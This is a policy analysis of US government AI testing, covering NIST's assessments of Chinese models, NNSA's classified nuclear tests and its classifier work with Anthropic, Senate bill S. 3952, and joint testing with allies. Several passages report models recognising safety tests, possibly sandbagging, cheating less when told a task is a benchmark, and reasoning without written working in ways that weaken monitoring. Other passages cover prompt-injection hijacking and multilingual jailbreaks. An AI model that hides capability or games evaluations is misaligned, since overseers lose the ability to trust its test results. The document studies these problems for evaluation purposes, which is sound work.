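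A more serious objection is that, in the security tests of July 2026, the centre ran the American models as the public gets them, including any separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without such programs. The centre warns that the Chinese companies' own online services might give different results.

Its justification is that people who download a model get it without the extra protection. This is convincing for misuse, because a criminal is unlikely to install a filter and can even remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. It is less convincing for hijacking. A company that builds an email agent on GLM-5.2 wants to be safe and can add its own filters, so it would learn more from a test in which both countries' models had the same filters.

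For the capability tests, the centre had the American models' screening programs switched off to measure the most the models could do. That is also reasonable, but it means that Opus 4.8's 38% on ExploitBench and its safeguard results come from different set-ups. An ordinary customer can't get the 38% score, because the safeguards would interfere.

### The politics of testing a rival

When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The model developer Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models. A model that follows instructions in an attacker's email has a fault, but that isn't evidence that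 anyone put the fault there on purpose.

The centre's best defence against the charge that it only wants to make Chinese models look bad is that its later results include findings in their favour. It reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its American counterpart, that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and that public attacks failed to hijack GLM-5.2. The centre also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check its set-up, and it used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests. Without those instructions, GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower.

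The selection of models is harder to defend. All five assessments are of Chinese models, and American models appear only for comparison. If an American developer's model does badly in a confidential test, the public may never hear of it. Outsiders also can't check the private benchmarks, where some of the largest gaps appeared.

Political pressure could also affect the quality of the assessments. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The standards centre needed about three weeks to test GLM-5.2. Its Kimi K3 study came out after a week and was much less thorough.

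### Models that recognise a test

All these results could be misleading if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

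A model can consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. In a capability test, the danger is that a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The 96% figure is not evidence of sandbagging. It also doesn't cast doubt on high scores, because recognising that a problem comes from a test doesn't help a model solve it unless the model cheats.

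Low scores are less reliable measures of a model's ability. GLM-5.2's 21% on ExploitBench shows that it can do at least that much, but a model with a reason to hide its skill could score 21% and be capable of more. Such a reason is easier to imagine in a test of cyberattacks than in a mathematics contest. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its own models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists this among the judgements that could be wrong.

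Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable. The centre's hijacking test takes place in a simulated office full of invented emails, and a model that notices the simulation may be more careful there than in a real office. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 can notice when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to near American levels within a few months.

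How much awareness changes behaviour seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found no significant change from telling agents only that they were being evaluated. Telling them the evaluation's purpose shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is.

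A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, which largely reveals the task's purpose. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and its author calls it very tentative.

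Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading a model's written reasoning, but this check is getting weaker. The British institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

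## What would the Department of Energy contribute?

The centre needs no classified information to test whether a model can repair software or resist hijacking. To test a model's answers about nuclear weapons, it needs the Department of Energy, whose weapons scientists are allowed to know which answers are correct.

### Tests with secret answers

In a test on bomb design, the questions may be secret as well as the answers, because a precise question shows which problems a bomb-maker has to solve. The marks are sensitive too, because they would show an engineer without a clearance which of the model's answers are correct, if he can read those answers.

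Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government treats information about nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever came up with it. A correct answer from a commercial chatbot could therefore be Restricted Data. The evaluator has to run the model on a classified network and let only cleared staff read the output. The developer gets whatever summary the classification rules allow.

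Three of the department's 17 laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do weapons work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and their scientists could mark such answers. NNSA's new cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services, is meant to connect its laboratories, factories and other sites (NNSA, 2026), so experts in New Mexico and California could in principle work on the same test. NNSA's announcement lists design, simulation, data analysis and Genesis Mission work as uses, but not testing commercial models.

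Supercomputers are more useful for running simulations than for testing an AI on a list of questions, which an ordinary server can handle. Testing whether AI agents could black out a region, for example, requires a realistic simulated grid for them to attack. Department officials already use AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

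It is debatable how much classified information evaluators need to test AI models for nuclear risks. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna non-proliferation institute VCDNP, suggests that the AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones partly because progress seems to require classified access. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, acknowledges the same difficulty but argues that evaluators can study the theft of nuclear material and attacks on nuclear sites without knowing how to build a bomb.

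The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) also argues that physical barriers and mature security protect the nuclear field better than they protect biology or computer security. A terrorist with a perfect weapon design would still need plutonium. The AI industry has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible. If it is right, the department's secrets are indispensable for testing a danger that is already fairly well contained. They are less useful in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers.

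### The joint testbed programme

Section 102 of S. 3952, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the head of NIST and the Energy Secretary a year to set up a joint testbed programme, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. National laboratories, other federal laboratories, NIST and companies of all sizes would work together to test AI systems and look for security weaknesses. The bill's stated aims are to develop standards and to encourage a "third-party ecosystem", meaning outside evaluators who could do such work themselves. The agencies could use an existing programme instead of creating a new one.

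The agencies would have to give priority to security vulnerabilities, using classified testbeds at the national laboratories if necessary. The bill names autonomous offensive cyber capabilities, weaknesses in AI software, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, along with threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. The agencies would also have to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Tests written for chatbots wouldn't work on these models, which don't answer questions in English. The bill also requires a hackathon.

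Another clause sets up a voluntary test programme for companies that sell general-purpose foundation models, or virtual agents and robots that contain them. A maker of warehouse robots could therefore ask for a test even if it had bought the underlying model from another company. No company would have to disclose anything.

Like section 101, section 102 has a clause that keeps the Department of Energy's laboratories from seeing a company's confidential material. This looks like a drafting mistake, because many of the tests would take place at those laboratories. Taken literally, the clause could stop a scientist at Los Alamos from seeing the unreleased model she was supposed to test. Adding the laboratories to the clause as permitted recipients would fix this.

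The measures of success are also odd. The agencies would judge the programme by how well it encouraged partnerships and by its effect on the integration and use of AI. They would not have to count the flaws that testers found or that developers then repaired. A programme that found serious problems and made companies more cautious about AI could score badly.

The programme would end seven years after the bill became law. Since the agencies could take a year to start it, it might run for only six. They would have to evaluate it within three years of the start, which would leave Congress about three years to decide whether to renew it. The centre would have no end date, so it could still be operating after the classified tests it relied on had ended.

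### Three levels of computing cost

The agencies would have to make tests as automated and reproducible as practical. They would also have to work out how much computing each test needs, look for ways to reduce it and, where practical, design tests that use high, medium and low amounts of computing.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory wants to know whether attackers could use a new model against the electricity grid. The model costs $5 per million tokens.

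| Level | What the model does | Runs | Tokens per run | Cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Answers 500 questions about grid security | 500 | 2,000 | $5 |
| Medium | Attacks 100 simulated substations, 10 times each | 1,000 | 500,000 | $2,500 |
| High | Runs teams of agents against 20 simulated regional grids, 50 times each | 1,000 | 50 million | $250,000 |

The high-cost test would also need a supercomputer to simulate the regional grids. A small company could afford the question test and perhaps the substation test. The laboratory could run the question test on every new version of the model, the substation test before each release, and the regional grid test only on models that had done worryingly well on the other two.

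This works only if the cheap test, the set of questions, correctly predicts how a model will do against the simulated grids. A model could do badly on the questions and still bring down a grid, because good tools and 50 attempts can make up for gaps in its knowledge. The laboratory would have to put several models through all three tests to check whether low scores on the questions go with failure against the grids. The bill's duty to research cheaper methods would cover this check but doesn't specifically require it.

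### Who would pay the laboratories?

Section 104 would normally require NIST to repay the department, under a written agreement, for any computers, testbeds or experts it used. This is fair to the laboratories, which would otherwise have to pay for another agency's work from their own budgets.

The laboratories' charges would seriously limit a centre with about $10 million a year. If a laboratory charged $400,000 a year for each cleared specialist, a team of five would cost $2 million, a fifth of the centre's budget. Running the invented high-cost test on four models would add another $1 million, not including supercomputer time. The centre would probably have to use the laboratories only for a few important tests and do everything else itself.

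Section 104 lets "the Secretary" waive repayment where necessary or appropriate for the missions of the Department of Commerce, but it doesn't specify which Secretary. The mention of Commerce's missions points to the Commerce Secretary, who would then be excusing his own department from repaying Energy. But section 102 uses "the Secretary" to mean the Energy Secretary, whose laboratories would bear the cost. Under a separate clause, nothing in these provisions lets Commerce use Energy's money, so a generous waiver might still cause a dispute.

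Section 104 also requires the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the work doesn't duplicate the activities of the department's laboratories or of "relevant industries". AI developers test their own models, so a company could argue that a government test of the same model was duplication. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of an independent test. Congress could avoid this by saying that repeating a test to check its result doesn't count as duplication.

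Under Section 103, the two departments could use AI and automated laboratories in the testbed programme to develop new materials, improve energy storage and support manufacturing. The scientists would mostly be using AI rather than evaluating it, though they would also have to produce benchmark data and tools for comparing models.

### The TEST AI Act

The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill with a narrower purpose, would have NIST and the Department of Energy run a pilot on AI systems that federal agencies use. These could include software for sorting benefit claims. The pilot would establish whether testbeds are a practical way to develop measurement standards for such systems, whereas S. 3952 is based on the assumption that they are.

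The bill would give the Commerce and Energy Secretaries 180 days to sign a memorandum giving NIST access to the Department of Energy's staff and facilities, though the Energy Secretary would decide how much access was necessary. Within another 90 days, the Commerce Secretary would set up a working group of at most ten people from the two departments, NIST, companies and universities. The group would then have a year to write a strategy.

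NIST would have two years from the bill's enactment to develop the testbeds according to that strategy. If everyone used all the time allowed, the strategy would be ready after about 21 months, leaving three months to build the testbeds. NIST would report to Congress within 180 days of finishing the first demonstration.

The strategy would cover reliability, performance, capability, security, interpretability (how well people can understand why a system produces its results), privacy, data bias and the limits within which a system is suitable for use. Section 102 of S. 3952 mentions neither privacy nor bias. The Commerce Department would have to publish the strategy, so outsiders could see what the government intended to measure. However, the TEST AI Act has no programme for commercial foundation models, no provision for classified tests and no rule on who pays the laboratories.

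Senators Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the bill in May 2025 with three colleagues. Four of the five lead the Senate's National Labs Caucus, which works to raise the laboratories' profile, according to *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (Office of Senator Jim Risch, 2025). Risch praised the Idaho National Laboratory in the announcement, so local interests probably play some part in the bill. Its choice of systems is still sensible, because the government can require tests of software it buys without regulating anyone else.

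### What the department has already done

Both bills would build on work that began under the Biden administration. The 2023 executive order required NIST to work with the department on test environments, and in 2024 the two agencies signed a memorandum that let the laboratories provide expertise and technical capacity to the centre. One priority was to develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

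President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, went into more detail about nuclear risks. It gave NNSA 120 days to seek to develop the capability to run rapid, systematic tests, including some that use Restricted Data. NNSA was to create automated evaluations and keep them up to date, build an interface for human red-teamers, and arrange ways to transfer models securely. The deadline fell a month after President Biden left office.

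The department still describes this as its job. *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*, a department web page, says that the department, through NNSA, leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk and coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats. A more general department page on AI, updated in May 2026, lists adversarial testing and assessments of models' scientific abilities. It says the department is "building" AI testbeds for developers, but gives no test results.

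Individual laboratories have their own groups. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened a Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research in 2023. In 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help people carry out biological laboratory work, using harmless tasks such as growing cells. Unlike DualChem, such an experiment can measure uplift.

### The nuclear tests with Anthropic

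The best-documented example of NNSA's work is its partnership with Anthropic. From April 2024, NNSA's experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet to test whether it would provide dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The public still doesn't know how much of this information the model could provide.

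After about a year, the partners started work on a defence. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA listed signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the signs with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

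NNSA couldn't share secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial prompts it generated from NNSA's examples. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

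The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

$$0.948h + (1-h) = 0.962$$

so $h$ is about 0.73. With 300 prompts, that means about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones. If a program makes no false alarms in 80 tries, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

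This matters because harmful conversations are rare in real use. If 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 1%, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. Only about one flag in a hundred would be right. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a flag in real use is correct.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that merely mentioned nuclear weapons. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but a single case isn't enough to establish a detection rate.

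A political dispute has since interfered with NNSA's testing of Claude. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that in 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, and that the department began reviewing all its contracts with the company. Relations seem to have improved, since Anthropic was contributing to the department's Genesis Mission by October. It is not publicly known whether NNSA is testing Claude again.

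A testing programme should not depend on whether the government likes a company or buys its products. If Anthropic's models are dangerous, NNSA needs to know even when no federal office may use them. The department's experts could also examine other companies' models through the centre. NIST says the centre's newer agreements allow classified testing.

### Testing in the Genesis Mission

The department's largest AI effort is now the Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It funded 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Its technical core is a platform that connects the department's supercomputers, experimental facilities and data (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission Platform*).

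Genesis includes testing, but mostly of the department's own tools. On one team, experts from all 17 laboratories build scientific models, and agents that run on American companies' frontier models. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, says the team also creates open tools and benchmarks for robustness, scientific validity and safety. The team also tests generalisability, which is how well a model performs on problems unlike those it was trained on.

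This team might typically test whether a model that predicts the strength of alloys is right about a new alloy. This work is valuable, and open benchmarks could also help NIST. But it won't establish whether a commercial chatbot could help a terrorist. The people who build the models are also responsible for testing them.

The latest agreement between the two agencies, a memorandum on Genesis that NIST and the department's Office of Science signed in August 2026, has a similar emphasis. NIST says they will cooperate on biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST will also contribute one project to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and another to build agents that detect cyberattacks on infrastructure and repair the damage. Its announcement doesn't mention testing frontier models, which was the main subject of the 2024 memorandum.

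The department is also less prominent in the newest classified testing. Executive Order 14409 gives the National Security Agency the decisive role in a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The Federal Register text names the Treasury, War, Homeland Security and Commerce Departments but not the Department of Energy, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate".

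### Is the department the right place?

There is almost no alternative to the Department of Energy for tests that involve nuclear weapons secrets. Building a second staff of weapons scientists at NIST would be slow and expensive, and would spread the secrets further. The case for using the department is also good for tests of attacks on simulated power grids, because it has both the computers and the subject knowledge. The case is much weaker for checking whether a chatbot summarises documents accurately, which NIST can do in public.

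Secrecy has drawbacks even where it is necessary. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the National Security Agency's role, asking who gets to evaluate the most powerful systems and who learns the results. The same questions apply to NNSA. S. 3952 calls for testbed tests to be transparent as well as replicable, but a classified test can't be transparent to the public.

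A second cleared team can replicate a classified test. Los Alamos and Livermore, which both design nuclear weapons, already review each other's weapons work and could do the same with AI tests. NNSA could also publish how many models it tested and whether the developers fixed the problems it found. Its list of warning signs for Anthropic shows that classified work can produce something people outside the government can use.

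Overlap between the department's tests and the centre's is a smaller problem than it appears. The centre's partner Scale made its DualChem benchmark to help agencies judge the risk of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop, and the department had planned classified evaluations of chemical risks. But DualChem's questions are unclassified, and a classified test could check whether the answers would matter to someone making a weapon. It would be useful to know if the two tests ranked the models differently. The agencies would waste effort if they asked a developer to set up the same access twice, or if each wrote the same testing software.

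The department's enthusiasm for AI is harder to deal with, because it gives the department a reason to hope that the tools it tests will pass. NNSA used AI to help develop Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle, and hopes that AI could drastically reduce the time it takes to field a new weapon (NNSA, 2026). The department is already deploying AI agents across its laboratories, according to Dille (2026). This experience can also make the department a better tester, because users know how the tools go wrong.

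It also depends on the companies it would test. Eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). OpenAI's share is $200 million, about 20 times the centre's annual budget, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. There is no public evidence that such support has influenced a test, but outsiders would have trouble detecting any influence if the results are secret.

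The government has faced this conflict before, when the Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The conflict would be milder under S. 3952, because the department would run voluntary tests and couldn't keep a model off the market. It would matter more under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the department run compulsory tests.

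Giving NIST a real share in the classified work would be a partial remedy. NIST staff with the right clearances could agree the scoring rules before a test and read the full results afterwards, so someone outside the department would know if it had played down a bad result. Section 102 would allow this arrangement, because it makes the programme a joint one, but doesn't require it.

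## How could testbeds be shared with allied countries?

The U.S. Senate bill S. 3952 would have the proposed centre coordinate with allies on "building testbeds and test environments". Governments can share a testbed in many ways, from agreeing how to count mistakes to letting foreign officials into a secure building. The centre and its foreign partners have already tried most of the easier ways.

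### From common methods to shared buildings

Suppose the United States and Britain both want to know whether a new AI model could break into a hospital's computer network. At a minimum, they could agree on what counts as a break-in and how many attempts the model gets. They could also use the same simulated hospital network, or each run the whole test and compare results. If the model hasn't been released yet, both governments need the developer's permission to test it. If the simulation copies weaknesses in real hospitals, the governments may want to keep it in one secure building and both send staff there.

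| What the countries share | Agreement on data | Agreement on secrecy | Company consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Definitions, settings and scoring rules | Hardly any | Not needed |
| Test sets | Who may hold, translate or change the tasks | Whether questions and answers stay private | Only if a company owns the tasks |
| Parallel runs of one test | Exchange of code, logs and transcripts | Who sees results before publication | Needed where a licence or terms of service forbid the test |
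| Access to an unreleased model | Which versions and design documents each country gets | How each country's law protects business secrets | Needed for each government |
| A secure facility | What may leave the building | Clearances and classification rules that both sides accept | Needed, with rules for protecting the model's weights |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on some common methods in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but not always giving every model the same instructions, because instructions that suit one model may make another look worse than it is. It doesn't cover red-teaming, uplift studies, how to write a new test or how to interpret the results, so the members have started with the easier questions.

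Countries that share test sets have to choose between openness and secrecy. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible but withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Even harmless test questions lose value once they are public.

Sharing access to an unreleased model would be awkward under S. 3952 because its limits on confidential material make no exception for allied institutes. A developer would have to give the material to the British institute separately. This is inconvenient but possible, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already worked directly with both institutes.

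The bill provides for classified testbeds at the national laboratories but has no provisions on foreign staff. For nuclear-related tests, Britain would be the obvious partner, because the two countries have exchanged information about nuclear weapons under a treaty since 1958. The United States has no such arrangement with Kenya or Singapore, which are also in the network.

### The network's three joint exercises

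The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It has published three joint exercises, all of which focused more on how to test models than on the models' scores.

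In a pilot exercise in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States', according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their programs picked out the final answer differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

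In a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the scores were even further apart, at 82.7 out of 100 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. Nobody had made a mistake, but the teams had deliberately written different instructions. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the wording. A gap of over 9 points is larger than many of the gaps between rival models, so a government could make its own country's model look better by writing more careful instructions for it.

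The participants concluded that testers should document their settings, and discussed registering experiment plans in advance. They also found it useful to report a range of scores from several sets of instructions instead of a single score.

The American institute also tested Llama in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. But the institute wrote all its worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap.

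Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

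Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, though results in all languages were within about 10–15% of those in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In five languages, including Mandarin and Kiswahili, models sometimes warned the user but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

Translation caused problems. Some translated prompts kept English names, which mixed languages oddly. The participants wanted testers to adapt prompts to each culture, but adapted prompts are harder to keep equivalent across languages. A country that wants to protect its own citizens should probably prefer the adapted prompts, and one that wants to compare languages should stay closer to the original.

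The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. An agent could pass, for example, by refusing to look for a fake passport or by ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

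The agent running on a large closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the one on a smaller open-weight model passed about 23%. A failure wasn't necessarily dangerous, because an agent could also fail some harmless tasks by refusing or by being unable to use its tools. Results were slightly better in English overall, but with so few tasks, a difference of a few points between languages means little.

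Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked their verdicts. The judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on an automatic judge could therefore get its least reliable results in the languages it has the fewest people to check.

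Britain led the part on cyberattacks, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how they varied the settings for two open models on Cybench and a similar set of security tasks, Intercode:

- One model got worse as the testers increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. The participants recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test.
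- Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Testers should set the limit high enough that raising it further hardly helps.
- The models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Testers should check that every task is possible.

The 2.5 million figure is out of date because newer agents can work usefully for much longer, but the advice on how to choose a limit is still good.

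The United States helped lead the first exercise but took no part in the third. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise as of November 2026. The network has since concentrated on written guidance and plans more guidance on agents.

### The American and British institutes

The United States has shared most with Britain. In 2024 the two countries' institutes agreed to run at least one joint test of a public model and to consider exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. By the end of that year they had tested two unreleased models together, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They have since worked together on projects including the hijacking tests of January 2025 and the assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

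The partnership also became part of a wider trade relationship. On 18 September 2025 the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. It names both institutes and has them work towards best practices in measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff. The memorandum isn't legally binding, commits no money and takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate economic deal.

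That condition soon mattered, because in December the United States suspended the agreement out of frustration with British trade barriers, including rules on food and industrial goods, according to *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Talks on nuclear technology reportedly resumed in February 2026, but those on AI stayed frozen, according to the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship*. In late October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described the revival as partial, with disputes over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules unresolved.

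The institutes published the Kimi K3 assessment during this freeze, so their technical work evidently didn't depend on the agreement. Access to unreleased American models was more vulnerable, because the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release. It has now reversed that decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Developers' consent is therefore not always enough for models to be shared, even with a close ally.

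In October 2025 the United States signed similar agreements with Japan and South Korea. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) promises to "refocus" the centre's partnership with Japan's AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk, the centre will also work with the Korean institute to align standards. McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025) notes that these agreements aren't binding either.

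Allies can also cooperate without the United States. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about frontier AI risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). But most of the leading closed models are American, so the two countries would still need American companies to give them access before release.

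### Section 111 of the Senate bill

Section 111 of S. 3952 would have the head of NIST seek "alliances or coalitions" with like-minded governments. Members would support standards work led by companies, share research data and expertise, agree on ways to protect AI models from cyberattacks, and coordinate on keeping technology from adversaries. Another aim is to get international bodies to adopt American technical standards. The section doesn't mention testbeds, so to share them with allies the centre would have to combine this section with its testbed function in section 101.

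The Secretaries of Commerce, Energy and State would help to write "technology trust criteria" for partners. The criteria would ensure that every partner has a "high level of scientific and technological advancement", and support the World Trade Organization's principles for standards, such as openness and consensus. They have little to do with a country's ability to keep secrets. Kenya wrote tasks for the network's third exercise but might not meet the advancement criterion. The United States could still work with emerging economies outside the coalition under a separate clause.

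Partners would also need sufficient intellectual property protections, safety standards and ways of managing risk. They would have to develop and coordinate research security and export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. These conditions make sense for sharing an unreleased model, because a partner with weak controls could let a rival copy it, but they are excessive for agreeing on how to score a mathematics test.

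China could not join until the US Trade Representative found, in a regular report to Congress, that China had kept the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American officials have complained about its compliance ever since, so the exclusion would probably last a long time. Even then, officials would have to send Congress a report that justified cooperation, assessed the risk of losing technology and addressed human rights.

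The test is odd for AI because China could fail it over industrial subsidies while running excellent safety tests, or pass it and still steal model weights. But the exclusion applies only to these coalitions and doesn't forbid other talks between the two governments. American experts could also keep working with Chinese ones in international standards bodies.

### Common methods and foreign rules

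NIST's list of the centre's tasks includes developing methods with other countries and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation. These tasks can conflict, because a regulator can use a good common test to enforce its rules. The EU's AI Office, which ran some of the cyber tests according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), also enforces European rules on general-purpose models. If the network's methods improve, the AI Office will find it easier to show that an American model falls short of them.

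Common methods can also make foreign regulation less burdensome. If ten governments accept the same test, a developer can run it once instead of preparing for ten different ones. The governments can still disagree about what result is acceptable, just as two countries can use the same speed cameras with different speed limits. Separating the test from the acceptable result is the best way to reconcile the centre's two tasks, though the separation isn't complete. Governments find it easier to regulate what they can measure, so the choice of which tests to develop is partly political.

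The centre also lists American "dominance" in standards as an aim, which is harder to defend. Other countries have less reason to help write a common method if they think it is meant to favour American companies. The network chose to base its guidance on the centre's draft AI 800-2, which suggests that the United States can get its methods adopted by making them useful.

### How many countries should take part?

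The main argument for a small coalition is secrecy. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks may contain working attacks, and each additional partner is another place they could leak from. A company might also show an unreleased model to two governments but refuse to show it to ten. Small groups can also settle technical problems faster. The three teams in the first exercise, for example, met every week and finished within two months.

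Including more countries could help catch problems that a small group would miss. Telugu and Hindi were among the languages in which the automatic judges did worst, and India isn't a member of the network. Kenya's institute contributed tasks on phishing and impersonation, which testers in London or Washington might not have thought of.

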